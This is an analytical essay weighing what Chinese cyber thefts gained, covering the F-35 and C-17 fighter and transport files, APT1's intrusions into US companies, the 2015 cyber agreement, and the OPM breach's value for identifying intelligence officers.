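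In October 2017, Australian officials disclosed another theft. An intruder had taken about 30 gigabytes of data, including files on the F-35, from a small defence subcontractor the year before. Fortune (2017) reported that the officials did not identify a culprit, but that the intruder used China Chopper, a tool Chinese hackers have often used. Other hackers can use it too, so this is the weakest of the four cases against China.

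### What they apparently missed

The 2009 thefts may not have included data on the F-35's most important systems. Officials told Gorman and colleagues that data on the flight controls and sensors was stored on computers physically isolated from the internet. The intruders reached a system that diagnoses maintenance problems in flight, but not the most sensitive material, according to Scientific American's *Unknown hackers steal details on U.S. Joint Strike Fighter project*.

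This is hard to reconcile with the later slides, which list radar data among the losses. A supplier might have kept the number of radar modules on an ordinary network and the software that controls them on an isolated one, or later intrusions might have reached isolated systems too. We don't know which. Published descriptions of the thefts mention neither the source code of the F-35's main software nor complete recipes for its coatings. But investigators could not read the encrypted data, so these omissions are only modest evidence that nobody took them.

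### Did the data arrive in time?

Stolen data can influence only the design decisions that engineers have not yet made or are still willing to change. Two Chinese stealth fighters entered service after the thefts. Chengdu Aircraft builds the larger J-20. Shenyang Aircraft built the FC-31, which journalists called the J-31, and developed it into the J-35 for aircraft carriers and the J-35A for the air force.

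| Aircraft | First flight | Entered service | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-22 | September 1997 | December 2005 | 8 |
| F-35 | December 2006 | July 2015 | 9 |
| J-20 | January 2011 | 2017 | 6 |
| FC-31/J-35 | October 2012 | About 2025 | 13 |

The J-20's basic shape almost certainly predates the known F-35 thefts. In 2001 the Chengdu designer Song Wencong and his colleagues published a study of a fighter with canards (small wings ahead of the main ones) and a body that contributes lift. The J-20 has broadly this layout, whereas the F-35 has no canards. The Chinese air force reportedly chose Chengdu's proposal by 2008, around the time of the intrusions that officials later described.

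Many details of the J-20's design were still open. The aircraft first flew publicly in January 2011, and in 2014 Chengdu flew a revised prototype with different air intakes and an electro-optical sensor under the nose. F-35 data from 2007 or 2008 could have influenced either version. The F-22 launcher images arrived in April 2010, when Chengdu still had years of weapons testing ahead. The translated F-35 test plan came sixteen months after the J-20's first flight, too late for the initial design but early enough for later testing. The Australian files came too late to help with much besides upgrades.

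The evidence for a connection with the F-35 is strongest for the FC-31. It resembles the F-35 more closely, and it first flew about five years after the earliest reported intrusions, which gave Shenyang more time to use the data. AIN (2016), a trade publication, wrote that the aircraft "is believed to be" dependent on stolen F-35 data, but didn't say who believed this. The FC-31 then took roughly thirteen years to go from first flight to service, longer than the other three aircraft. Part of the delay probably came from a lack of customers and from redesigning the aircraft for carriers. Still, if the stolen data did give Shenyang a head start, the company lost much of that lead afterwards.

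China developed the J-20 faster than many Americans expected. Just before the jet's public flight, Robert Gates, then US defence secretary, said that China might be further ahead than American intelligence had predicted, according to Government Executive's *As China Shows Off J-20 Stealth Fighter, A Bit of Context* (2016). This could mean that theft helped, or equally that the intelligence agencies had underestimated Chinese engineers.

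### Airframe and coatings

Gilli and Gilli argued in The Diplomat in 2019 that China lagged in stealth, jet engines and aerospace software. Stealth depends on shape and on materials that absorb radar waves. Outsiders can compare the shapes of Chinese and American aircraft from photographs, even if they know nothing about thefts. Both the J-20 and the F-35 have a bump in front of each air intake that replaces a heavier mechanism for controlling airflow. But this resemblance is weak evidence of computer intrusion, because Lockheed had publicly tested this kind of intake in the 1990s and China had used it on an export fighter before the J-20 flew.

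Stolen data would be more valuable for features that photographs don't show, such as edge treatments, joints and coatings. Of the items on the NSA slides, the edge treatments fit this description best. Chinese engineers could have learned from that data what the Americans had chosen, though perhaps not how to apply the material consistently to hundreds of aircraft.

Such details affect how far away a radar can detect an aircraft. That distance grows with the fourth root of the aircraft's radar cross-section, which measures how large it looks on radar. If a copy's cross-section is ten times the original's, the same radar will detect it from about 1.8 times as far away. That is a serious disadvantage against an F-22, but the copy may still be much harder to find than an ordinary fighter. Critics of the J-20 think its canards and engine nozzles make it easier to detect from some angles. Nobody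 outside China has published a reliable measurement of its radar cross-section, so their claim is plausible but unproven.

### Engines

Engines were the strongest part of the case that China was behind. Gilli and Gilli pointed out in The Diplomat that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure would be unacceptable for a single-engine fighter such as the F-35. If that meant one failure in every thousand flights, 100 aircraft that each flew 150 times a year would have 15 engine failures a year. Gilli and Gilli also cited problems with the engine of the J-15, an older Chinese carrier fighter.

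China has since made a lot of progress on jet engines. The first J-20s used Russian AL-31 engines. According to the Pentagon's 2022 report on the Chinese military, the J-20 and the older J-10 were switching to the Chinese WS-10 by the end of 2021. Photographs from 2023 appear to show a J-20 flying with two WS-15s, a more powerful Chinese engine meant to let the jet cruise faster than sound without afterburners. The first FC-31 also flew with Russian engines, while the J-35 uses Chinese ones. China has not published failure rates or service lives for these engines, so they may still need more maintenance than American ones.

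The stolen schematics probably explain little of China's progress on fighter engines. The slides mention cooling the exhaust and reducing the engine's visibility, which are different problems from making turbine blades that survive extreme heat. China had been working on both the WS-10 and the WS-15 before 2007, and the J-20 still relied on Russian engines for years after the theft. If the F-35 files had contained a shortcut to a reliable fighter engine, Chengdu would presumably have replaced the Russian engines sooner.

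Chinese institutions were also still seeking engine expertise after the intrusions. Yu Long, an engineer at United Technologies, took documents on F-22 and F-35 engines and accepted a place in the Thousand Talents Program, according to Kidwell's *A case of economic espionage*. Yu wrote that his work would "help China to mature its own aircraft engines". This was insider theft, and US agents arrested him in 2014. The case suggests that the earlier files had not given China everything it needed, though a spy agency may keep collecting even when it has enough.

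### Radar, sensors and software

The sensor that Chengdu added under the J-20's nose resembles one on the F-35, and the timing would have allowed stolen data to help. But the F-35's sensor sits behind a large faceted window that anyone can photograph, and its purpose was public. Chinese engineers could have copied the idea from photographs and developed the optics and electronics themselves. China also had experience with modern radars on other aircraft before the J-20 entered service, and Gilli and Gilli did not list radar among the lagging technologies.

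Software is harder to judge. The F-35 combines information from several sensors into one picture for the pilot, and stolen drawings of an antenna would not teach anyone to write the code that does this. Some American opinions have become more favourable since 2019. In 2022 General Kenneth Wilsbach, then commander of US air forces in the Pacific, said that F-35s had come fairly close to J-20s over the East China Sea and that he was relatively impressed with the command and control of the Chinese aircraft. One officer's impression of a peacetime encounter doesn't show whether the J-20's software is as good as the F-35's, but it makes it harder to assume that Chinese software is poor.

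### How the 2019 verdict has aged

The doubts about China's engines have proved the least accurate. China once depended on Russia for its best fighter engines but now mass-produces its own, although their reliability remains uncertain.

China has also shown that it can build stealth fighters in large numbers. The United States stopped F-22 production at 187 aircraft, while estimates of the J-20 fleet in 2025 ranged from over 200 to over 300. China displayed the J-20A, the two-seat J-20S and the J-35A at a military parade that September, and released video of a J-35 taking off from the carrier Fujian. The United States and its allies still had far more stealth fighters, as Lockheed Martin had delivered over 1,200 F-35s.

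Newer Chinese prototypes suggest that the country's aircraft industry can do more than imitate. In December 2024, two large tailless combat aircraft were seen flying over China, one from Chengdu with three engines and one from Shenyang with two. Neither looks like the F-35 or the F-22, so Chinese designers could not have got these shapes from the stolen fighter files. They may be bad aircraft, and a prototype is far from a working fleet. But the Pentagon judged in a December 2024 report that the Chinese air force was quickly approaching American standards in aircraft and drones.

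Some of the verdict still holds. In *The myth of Russia and China's peer stealth threat*, Gargagliano (2025) rightly objects that counting J-20s alongside F-22s and F-35s doesn't measure their quality. Nobody has tested these aircraft against each other in combat. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* also allowed that China could progress through long and expensive trial and error, which fairly describes how it has developed its aircraft engines.

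China's progress since 2019 is better evidence that it could catch up than that stolen data made this possible. Most of the visible improvement came at least a decade after the first F-35 intrusions, and the largest gains were in engines, where the known stolen data seems least useful.

### Years saved

The time available limits how much the data could have helped with the J-20. If Chengdu began using F-35 files at the start of 2008, it had three years until the first flight. If the files reduced the necessary work by a fraction *s*, reaching first flight from that date would have taken 3/(1 − *s*) years without them.

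| Work saved by the files | Time needed without them | Years saved |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 years | 0.3 |
| 25% | 4 years | 1 |
| 50% | 6 years | 3 |

The time saving in the last row would require a remarkable theft, because the two aircraft differ in layout, engines and size. A saving of a few months to a year before first flight seems more plausible to me than three years, but the public evidence can't rule out any of these numbers, including zero. The files might also have saved time in testing after the first flight. The F-35 test plan could have shown Chinese engineers which tests to run and in what order, though not what the results would be for their own aircraft.

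The C-17 theft may have saved China more time than the fighter thefts did. China was developing a similar transport, the Y-20, which first flew in January 2013, about three years after the files arrived, and entered service in 2016. The hackers wrote that they had files on the C-17's landing gear, flight controls and airdrop system, and that experts had told them nobody in China had seen such material before. But China also had Ukrainian help and experience with Russian transports, so even for the Y-20, the theft was one of several sources.

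### Learning how to fight the F-35

Stolen data can help an air force fight the F-35 even if its country's industry can't build one. Gorman and colleagues reported in 2009 that the theft might make the aircraft easier to defend against. An engineer could use the heating maps to decide which infrared wavelengths a sensor should detect and from which direction. Performance statistics, which also interested the intruders, could help pilots plan their tactics.

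The radar data would be useful too. If all the modules in a radar are alike, adding more increases its power, narrows its beam and enlarges the area that receives echoes. Its range for a given target then grows roughly as *N*^(3/4), where *N* is the number of modules, so overestimating the number by 20% means overestimating the range by about 15%. An accurate count helps an opponent judge from how far away an F-35 can detect them. But enthusiasts have tried to count the modules in published photographs, so the stolen data may only have confirmed a number that China could have estimated anyway.

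Such data becomes less useful as the Americans change the aircraft's software and tactics, and the most useful details may have been on the isolated computers. No public evidence shows that a Chinese radar, missile or jammer works better because of these files. The argument that they helped China develop countermeasures rests on how clearly the reported data would suit that purpose, but most claims about copied parts have less public evidence behind them.

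### Money saved

Claims that the theft saved China money have the least support. Kidwell, in *Cyber espionage for the Chinese government*, asserts that the C-17 files let China reverse-engineer many components and save much time and money on research and testing. She is the historian of the US Air Force investigative office that worked on the case, but she names no component and gives no evidence from the Chinese side.

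As in the Xiaorong You case, the figures in court measured development costs, not China's gain. Prosecutors valued seven C-17 manuals at $1.5 million to $1.9 million, while Su's expert put them at about $742,000. At the prosecutors' upper figure, a manual was worth about $271,000 on average. Multiplying that by the 85,000 files that the hackers claimed would give about $23 billion, which is far too high because most files are not manuals and many would have been useless to China.

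The savings from the F-35 test plan are similarly hard to estimate. At the $200 an hour that prosecutors used for C-17 engineering, its 59,959 hours of work would be worth about $12 million. China would have saved that much only if it had needed the same plan and would otherwise have paid American rates to write it, but Chengdu had to write a plan for a different aircraft. The files may still have been a bargain, since stealing them probably cost much less than the programmes they could have helped, but nobody outside China knows how much Chinese spending they replaced.

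## What did the APT1 intrusions do for Chinese industry?

Files on the F-35 could help only an air force and a few aircraft makers. The hackers that security researchers call APT1 stole from companies in many industries, including direct competitors of Chinese firms, so their thefts are a better case for studying whether Chinese industry benefited. APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", a term for skilled intruders who stay in a network for a long time.

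### What Mandiant found

The main account of the group is *APT1* (2013), a report by Mandiant, an American firm that investigates computer break-ins. Mandiant had found 141 victims in 20 industries since 2006, 115 of them in the United States. The intruders usually got in with an email that seemed to come from a colleague. When one recipient replied that he wasn't sure the message was genuine, someone in the group wrote back within 20 minutes to say it was.

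The intruders kept access for an average of 356 days in the 91 cases Mandiant could measure, and for almost five years in the longest case. They took blueprints, manufacturing processes, test results, business plans, pricing documents and executives' emails.

Mandiant extrapolated that the group had stolen hundreds of terabytes in total. Investigators often couldn't tell how much the group had taken, because it deleted its compressed archives after copying them. The largest theft they observed was 6.5 terabytes from one organisation over ten months. Even a total of 200 terabytes would average 1.4 terabytes per victim. US prosecutors later said the same hackers took at least 1.4 gigabytes from the reactor builder Westinghouse, a thousandth of that average. A few very large thefts may make up most of the total, or Mandiant's estimate may be too high.

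Mandiant concluded that APT1 was Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army. Over two years it watched the intruders log in to their own servers 1,905 times, and in 97% of these sessions their computers had a keyboard setting for simplified Chinese. Their relay tool led back to 614 internet addresses, 613 of them in four network blocks in Shanghai. Some of these networks served the district where Unit 61398 had a 12-storey building. The unit recruited people with English and computing skills, and state-owned China Telecom had agreed to provide it with fibre-optic connections. The only alternative Mandiant allowed for, which it thought unlikely, was that a different secret organisation was doing the same work just outside the unit's gates.

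American prosecutors added evidence about individuals in *United States of America v. Wang Dong* (United States District Court, 2014), the indictment of five officers of Unit 61398. It identifies one of them as "UglyGorilla", a hacker whose nickname Mandiant had published the year before. The group tended to switch some of its internet domains on when offices opened in Shanghai and off at lunchtime, in the evening and over the weekend. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's summary, three of the officers broke into computers and the other two gave support, such as managing these domains.

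### Did the thefts follow China's industrial plans?

Mandiant found that APT1 had targeted at least four of the seven "strategic emerging industries" in China's five-year plan for 2011–2015. *Commercial Cyber Espionage and Barriers to Digital Trade in China*, a 2015 chapter by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, lists 22 Chinese groups that stole from makers of high-end equipment, 19 that stole from next-generation information technology firms and only 3 that stole from clean energy technology firms. A witness told the commission that the plan was almost a to-do list for the hackers.

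The match is weaker evidence than it seems. The seven categories also include new materials and biotechnology, and cover so much of modern industry that a thief who picked advanced foreign companies at random would hit several of the categories. Mandiant itself thought that APT1 stole constantly from a huge range of industries rather than working through them systematically. Many of the intrusions also came before the plan, although Chinese leaders had wanted some of these technologies for much longer.

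Even a perfect match would show only what the hackers wanted. Mandiant admitted that it had no direct evidence of who received the data or how they processed it. Its best example of a possible benefit involved a company in a wholesale industry that APT1 broke into in 2008. Over the next two and a half years, the intruders repeatedly read the email of the company's chief executive and top lawyer. During that time, news organisations reported that China had negotiated a double-digit percentage cut in the price of one of the company's main commodities. Mandiant conceded that this could be a coincidence, and the 2008 financial crisis lowered many commodity prices.

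Mandiant also argued that it would be surprising if such a large campaign continued without the results reaching anyone who could use them. This is reasonable, but an intelligence unit may keep its budget because it delivers a lot of files, whether or not any factory uses them to make better products.

### The Chinese objections

The Chinese government denied the accusations. The Ministry of Defence said the military had never supported hacking, and that Mandiant had no technical basis for linking internet addresses and a building to particular hackers. It added that many attacks on Chinese military computers came from American addresses, but that it had never accused the US government of them. The Foreign Ministry called the 2014 indictment a fabrication and suspended a joint working group on cyber issues. After Edward Snowden's leaks indicated that the National Security Agency had broken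 into the network of the Chinese company Huawei, the ministry accused Washington of double standards.

Wang (2016), a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, makes the most developed objections in *China's Alternative Roles in Countering International Economic Cyber Espionage*. Wang calls the Chinese government's replies "consistent but evasive" because it would not clarify whether it had sponsored such intrusions, but thinks the accusers have not proved their case. Tracing an attack to China doesn't show that the government ordered it, and security firms and intelligence agencies have reasons to exaggerate the threat. Wang also doubts that the alleged hackers were skilled enough for such complex work, since they used simple tricks and poor English.

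The argument about skill is the least convincing, because the hackers got into well over a hundred organisations with simple tricks. The warning about attribution is fair when the only evidence is an internet address, which a hacker can disguise, but Mandiant and the prosecutors had much more, including working hours, nicknames and the unit's location. No court has tested the evidence, because the officers never stood trial.

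Wang's objections to the claimed benefits are stronger. Wang argues that theft can't be the main source of China's progress, because research is systematic and cumulative while stolen secrets are random and fragmented. American sceptics such as Lindsay make a similar argument about absorbing stolen secrets. Wang also points out that nobody has shown how secrets got from military hackers to state-owned companies and then into finished products.

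One detail in the indictment, which Wang does not discuss, fills part of this gap. Prosecutors allege that between 2006 and 2009 Unit 61398 assigned one of the five officers to do programming work for a state-owned company. The work included a secret database for intelligence on the iron and steel industries, including American companies. The same company was in trade disputes with US steelmakers. If the allegation is true, at least one Chinese company was a paying customer of the hackers' unit. Prosecutors do not say that stolen files went into the database, or that it helped anyone make better steel.

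### Six victims

The indictment names five companies and a trade union as victims. It is the best public evidence of what the unit wanted from commercial targets, but prosecutors chose these cases, so they may not be typical.

| Victim | What the hackers took | What the victim was doing at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse | Designs for pipes in a nuclear plant, and executives' emails | Building four reactors in China and negotiating over more |
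| SolarWorld | Thousands of emails and files on finances, costs, production and legal strategy | Leading a trade case against Chinese solar companies |
| US Steel | Names and descriptions of more than 1,700 computers | Fighting two trade cases over steel pipes |
| Allegheny Technologies | Login details of more than 7,000 employees | Running a joint venture with a Chinese company while opposing it in a trade dispute |
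| United Steelworkers | Emails of senior staff about trade strategy | Campaigning against Chinese trade practices |
| Alcoa | At least 2,907 emails and 863 attachments | Buying a stake in a foreign mining company with a Chinese partner |

Very little of the stolen data described in the indictment is technology. Only two of the 31 counts, one for economic espionage and one for theft of trade secrets, charge the hackers with stealing a trade secret, and both concern the same compressed file of pipe designs from Westinghouse. Prosecutors may have left out similar charges that they didn't think they could prove, so the counts may understate how much technology the hackers took. But the data stolen from US Steel and Allegheny was useful mainly for breaking into more computers, and the indictment does not describe what the hackers took afterwards.

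The timing suggests that the hackers were often after plans and negotiating positions. They stole Allegheny's login details the day after a board meeting of its joint venture in Shanghai. They took the union's emails on the day it called for action against Chinese car parts, and again two days after it publicly urged Congress to allow new duties. The second set of emails revealed that the union would not seek to extend certain tariffs, a decision it had not yet announced. SolarWorld (2014) pointed out in a press statement that four of the six victims had filed trade cases against Chinese industries.

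Knowing the other side's legal strategy apparently didn't win these cases for the Chinese side. The US Commerce Department imposed duties on Chinese solar products and steel pipes, and imports of the pipes then fell sharply. The World Trade Organization decided Allegheny's dispute in the American company's favour. Nothing in the indictment indicates that the stolen emails kept duties on Chinese companies lower, though they might have.

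The USCC recounts an October 2015 Financial Times report that, according to US authorities, three state-owned companies had gained an advantage from the hacking: the steelmaker Baosteel, the aluminium company Chinalco and the nuclear company SNPTC. That claim goes further than the indictment, which mostly describes what the stolen information would have enabled a competitor to do.

### Prices are easier to use than blueprints

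Firms can use stolen business information without most of the problems they face in absorbing stolen technology. A manager who learns the lowest price a supplier will accept can use it at the next meeting.

Suppose a Chinese utility would pay up to $100 million for some equipment and the foreign seller would accept $80 million. Without inside knowledge, they might settle on $90 million. If the utility has read the seller's emails, it may hold out for $81 million and save $9 million. The seller loses that money, but the utility gets the same equipment and knows no more about how to make it. The information is also worthless once the two sides have signed the contract.

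Wang gives an example in which China was the victim, writing that mining companies in Australia learned the average profit margins of Chinese steelmakers, who then paid hundreds of millions of dollars more for iron ore. In 2010 a Chinese court convicted four employees of the mining company Rio Tinto of taking bribes and stealing commercial secrets. If Wang is right about the cost, one piece of business information can be worth a lot even to people who learn nothing about making steel from it.

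Stolen business information can still affect an industry in the long run. The hackers took spreadsheets from SolarWorld's chief financial officer that showed the company's cash flow. According to the indictment, a competitor could have worked out how long SolarWorld would survive a shock, and used its production costs to undercut it. If that drove SolarWorld out of business, Chinese companies would gain market share without improving their panels. They might later spend the extra revenue on research, in which case the theft would indirectly help to close a technology gap.

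### Westinghouse and China's reactors

Westinghouse is the clearest case of stolen technology. In 2007 it agreed with a Chinese company to build four AP1000 reactors in China and transfer some of the technology, and they negotiated the details until 2013. The contracts barred the Chinese company from using the technology for military purposes and from exporting parts for reactors that competed with Westinghouse's. In May 2010 a hacker stole specifications for the pipes, their supports and their routes through the buildings. The prosecutors thought these would let a competitor build a similar plant without paying to design its own piping.

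Chinese engineers were already helping to build the plant, so they were well placed to use these files but may not have needed them much. A plant's owner has to know where the pipes run in order to maintain them, and by late 2010 Westinghouse had reportedly handed over more than 75,000 documents under the contract. The theft may have given China some drawings earlier, or drawings that Westinghouse meant to keep. But it couldn't give China the right to use them, so a Chinese company that exported an obvious copy would have risked a lawsuit.

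China's nuclear industry did advance afterwards. The first of the four AP1000s began commercial operation in 2018, about five years late. Chinese companies also developed a larger reactor, the CAP1400, from technology that Westinghouse had licensed to them, and the first one started supplying electricity in 2024. Because the CAP1400 is bigger, its designers would have had to rework much of the piping anyway. The Hualong One, which China has exported to Pakistan, is based mainly on French designs that China had bought and adapted since the 1980s.

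Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017, mainly because of huge cost overruns on reactors in Georgia and South Carolina. China kept building reactors at home, which gave its suppliers and construction crews practice that American ones lacked. The licence and this steady work explain far more of China's progress than the stolen file on pipes could. The stolen emails may have been more useful in the short term, since they included Westinghouse's strategy for negotiating over further reactors and its worries that its partner would become a competitor.

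### SolarWorld and China's solar panels

At first sight, SolarWorld better fits the claim that theft destroyed a competitor. Hackers broke into the German company's American subsidiaries at least 13 times between May and September 2012. SolarWorld became insolvent in 2017 and sold its Oregon factory the following year. By the early 2020s, China had more than 80% of the world's capacity at every main stage of making solar panels.

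But China was already the largest producer of solar panels before the first of these intrusions, and the indictment says that SolarWorld was rapidly losing market share to Chinese rivals around the time of the theft. Several Chinese manufacturers had reported rising sales every year from 2009 to 2011. In 2012, the year of the theft, their sales fell and their profit margins dropped to five-year lows. American duties and a worldwide glut of panels probably contributed to the decline, so the stolen data may still have been useful, but any benefit was too small to outweigh other forces that year.

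China's success has many other explanations. The US Commerce Department found that Chinese manufacturers had received unfair subsidies and sold solar panels below fair value. Chinese firms bought production lines from European equipment makers and built much bigger factories than their rivals. SolarWorld had signed long-term contracts for polysilicon, the main raw material, before the price fell by more than 90%. In 2016 an American court ordered one of SolarWorld's subsidiaries to pay a supplier almost $800 million over such contracts.

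The best candidate for a technological benefit is help in making PERC solar cells, which reflect light that would otherwise escape through the back of the cell. SolarWorld was an early manufacturer, and its American subsidiary later complained that the hackers had stolen information about the technology, which helped Chinese rivals catch up sooner. This is plausible, because the stolen files included details of production lines. However, researchers in Australia had published the basic design in 1989, some founders and engineers of Chinese solar companies had trained in the same laboratory, and equipment makers sold machines for producing the cells. The theft might have saved Chinese companies some months of experiments on the factory floor, but they would almost certainly have made PERC cells eventually without it.

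### The 2015 agreement as a test

If Chinese industry depended on a steady supply of stolen secrets, it should have suffered when the supply fell. Obama and Xi reached an agreement against commercial cyber theft during Xi's visit to Washington in September 2015, which should have reduced that supply. Shortly before the visit, China quietly arrested several hackers at the US government's request, according to a newspaper report cited by the USCC. In the year after the agreement, China made similar commitments to Britain and Germany.

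Chinese intrusions did fall, by 90% in two years according to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), which cited the FireEye figures mentioned earlier. But FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) makes it hard to credit the agreement alone. The firm reviewed 72 groups and found that the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. Xi was centralising the military's cyber forces at the time and cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own ends. The firm also credited public exposure and American pressure. In a Reuters interview that NDTV carried, FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, said embarrassment over the 2013 report and the indictment had helped. Mandia had founded the company that wrote the 2013 report, so he had an interest in this explanation, although it may be right.

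The fall may also have been smaller than it looked. The blog emptywheel criticized FireEye for not showing where the decline had occurred, and noted that the numbers might rise as companies discovered older intrusions. This is a serious problem, because APT1 had typically stayed in a network for about a year. An intrusion that began in late 2015 could easily have escaped notice until after FireEye published its report in June 2016. FireEye still saw 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the agreement. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, described the remaining attacks as more focused, and a few well-targeted thefts may do more damage than many random ones.

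American prosecutors later alleged that commercial theft had continued or resumed. In 2017 they charged three employees of a Chinese security company with stealing from several firms, including Trimble, which was developing more accurate satellite positioning for phones. The Trimble theft allegedly took place between December 2015 and March 2016, within months of the agreement. The indictment did not accuse the Chinese government of ordering the thefts. When prosecutors charged the two hackers with ties to the Ministry of State Security in 2018, US officials said China had broken its promise. Later cases involved aircraft engines and other advanced products.

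China's catch-up shows no obvious pause in these years. China rose from 29th place in the World Intellectual Property Organization's Global Innovation Index in 2015 to 14th in 2019. The index combines many measures and is a crude guide to technology gaps, but a sudden loss of essential knowledge should have made such a steady rise less likely.

Even so, the comparison is weak evidence, because stolen data takes time to become a product. If that takes five years, files stolen in 2010–2014 would still have contributed to new products in 2015–2019. The effects of a lull between 2014 and 2017 would have appeared in about 2019–2022, when the pandemic and American export controls were also affecting Chinese companies. China also found substitutes for theft. Beijing launched its "Made in China 2025" industrial plan in 2015, and Chinese companies made a record level of foreign acquisitions in 2016,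 including the German robot maker Kuka. Even if theft had mattered a great deal, these other sources of technology could have hidden the effect of losing it.

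## What was the OPM breach worth, given that it transferred no technology?

The records stolen from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) were mainly useful to a spy service that wanted to know who worked for its opponent, whereas a company could use the emails stolen from Westinghouse or SolarWorld to negotiate or compete.

### What the intruders took

OPM announced two thefts in 2015. According to OPM's *Cybersecurity Resource Center*, intruders took the personnel files of 4.2 million current and former federal employees, including their Social Security numbers, job assignments and training records. They also took background-investigation records on 21.5 million people. Of these, 19.7 million had applied for an investigation, and most of the rest were applicants' spouses or partners. About 3.6 million people were in both sets, so the two thefts affected 22.1 million people in total.

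Some of the background records included fingerprints. In September 2015, OPM (2015) raised its count of people whose fingerprints were stolen from 1.1 million to 5.6 million, after finding archived records that nobody had analysed.

The government uses these investigations to decide whom it can trust with sensitive work. Applicants for national security positions fill in a long form called the SF-86. They list where they have lived, studied and worked, name relatives and acquaintances, and answer questions about their health, finances, criminal record and foreign contacts. Some files also contained findings from investigators' interviews, which could include things the applicant hadn't written down.

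US officials attribute the thefts to China, which denied responsibility. No court has tested that attribution. The closest case was against Yu Pingan, whom the FBI arrested in 2017 for supplying malware that intruders had used against OPM and others. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit computer hacking, according to Beyond Identity's *Office of Personnel Management data breach*. His plea doesn't establish who ordered the theft or received the records.

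### How to find a spy in a personnel file

CIA officers often work abroad under cover as diplomats. The CIA keeps its own personnel records, so an officer who claims to work for the State Department may be missing from OPM's files. Knake's *The OPM Hack* describes how China might exploit this. An analyst would look up every American diplomat in Beijing and mark the ones without a file. Surveillance teams would then follow those people, and any Chinese official who met them would become a suspect.

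The method would make mistakes, which other data could help to correct. Suppose an embassy has 200 diplomats, 20 of whom are really CIA officers. The analyst finds no file for 18 of the officers, but also finds none for 9 real diplomats because of spelling errors and gaps in the data. Two thirds of the 27 people without files are therefore CIA officers. Suppose travel records then show suspicious trips for half of the CIA officers and 5% of the real diplomats. If the analyst keeps only people who have no file and took suspicious trips, about 95% of those left are CIA officers, but the list includes only 9 of the 20.

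Knake, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, doubted that the CIA had left its officers open to such a simple check. He also said the records couldn't expose officers without official cover, such as those posing as businesspeople. Because the US government knew what it had lost, it could also keep exposed officers at home. That would limit the danger, but China would still gain if experienced officers had to spend the rest of their careers in desk jobs.

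The files could also help China choose people to recruit. Knake thought commentators exaggerated the risk of blackmail, since he knew of only one American case since the Second World War in which it had played a part. The clearance process also removes some of the leverage, because a foreign spy can't threaten to tell the government about past drug use that an applicant has already disclosed.

But Knake also noted that Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen, two of the most damaging American traitors, spied for money. That makes the financial details in the files look more useful, because an intelligence service that wants to buy secrets could use them to find people in debt.

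### Combining the thefts

Data from three other large thefts could fill gaps in the OPM records. Most of the datasets include Social Security numbers, so it is easy to match people across them.

| Source | Size | What it adds | How to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthem, a health insurer | Nearly 80 million people | Employers, incomes and addresses | Social Security number |
| Equifax, a credit bureau | 145–150 million people | Newer addresses and some driving licence numbers | Social Security number |
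| Marriott, a hotel group | Up to 383 million guest records | Hotel stays and some passport numbers | Name and birth date |

Some descriptions exaggerate what this combination contains. A Cipher Brief opinion piece, whose author's company is building secure communications systems, says the Equifax theft handed over Americans' financial histories and the Anthem theft compromised health records. But Equifax said the intruders had not reached its main credit-reporting databases, and Anthem found no evidence that they took diagnoses or insurance claims. An analyst could use these files to find out where somebody lived and worked, but usually not their debts or illnesses, for which the OPM forms were a better source.

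It is also unclear whether one Chinese agency holds all four datasets. US prosecutors charged four Chinese military officers over Equifax, but did not allege in their Anthem indictment that the hackers worked for the state. US officials have blamed China for the Marriott theft but have made less evidence public.

### What do we know about how China used the records?

The theft and the American response are well documented. Douglas Wise, a former deputy director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said that US agencies assessed the damage and changed how they screened job applicants, according to Foreign Policy's *China Used Stolen Data to Expose CIA Operatives in Africa and Europe*. But no public document identifies an American whom China exposed or recruited by using an OPM file.

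There is also little sign that the thieves sold the data to criminals. Government Executive's *10 years after OPM data breach, identity protection benefits for affected feds* (2026) reports that OPM signed contracts worth up to $756 million for identity protection, then declined to extend the programme, partly because there had been so few recent claims. A legal settlement made $63 million available to victims, but only about 5,000 people received money, for a total of $4.8 million. So few claims and payouts are consistent with theft by a spy agency, though victims may have struggled to prove that a particular fraud began with OPM. These sums also measure what the breach cost the United States, and China could have gained much more or much less than that.

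The most serious claims come from unnamed officials. In September 2015, *CIA Withdrew Officers From US Embassy In Beijing After OPM Breach* (Dissent, 2015) relayed a press report that the CIA had pulled officers out of the embassy as a precaution. If the report is true, the breach disrupted American spying even if China never identified any of those officers.

A month earlier, two officials had told the Los Angeles Times that hacking had compromised at least one secret network of American engineers and scientists who gave technical help to undercover agents. According to The New American's summary of the story, officials had seen evidence that China's Ministry of State Security was combining data from OPM, Anthem and United Airlines. This is the most direct claim that China used the records, but the officials didn't publish the evidence.

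Foreign Policy later reported, citing three former officials, that from about 2013 Chinese intelligence was quickly identifying undercover CIA officers who flew into countries in Africa and Europe. Surveillance sometimes began as soon as they had passed through passport control. US officials thought China had probably matched stolen personnel records with travel and other data.

The timing makes it hard to attribute the earliest cases to the OPM breach. Intruders first got into OPM's systems in July 2012, according to Identity Week's *OPM slammed in congressional report on biometric leak*, but as far as is publicly known, they didn't copy the background records until mid-2014. Foreign Policy says it isn't clear exactly when the compromise happened, so an earlier theft may have gone unnoticed. But China had other ways to identify officers. It had been building databases of flights and passengers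 since about 2010, and had stolen biometric data from Bangkok's international airport.

The OPM breach also doesn't explain how China destroyed the CIA's network there, imprisoning or killing dozens of people between 2010 and about 2012. Foreign Policy attributes this to a flaw in the system that CIA officers used to communicate with their agents.

Other claims are more speculative. US officials suspected that China had given OPM data to Russia, which then used differences in pay to identify CIA officers at the Moscow embassy. This explanation fits the evidence poorly, because OPM found no sign that intruders had reached payroll records. Officials also wondered whether the breach explained a rise in attempts to recruit Chinese American translators, and some worried that China had secretly altered people's files to gain leverage over them. They offered no public evidence for either idea.

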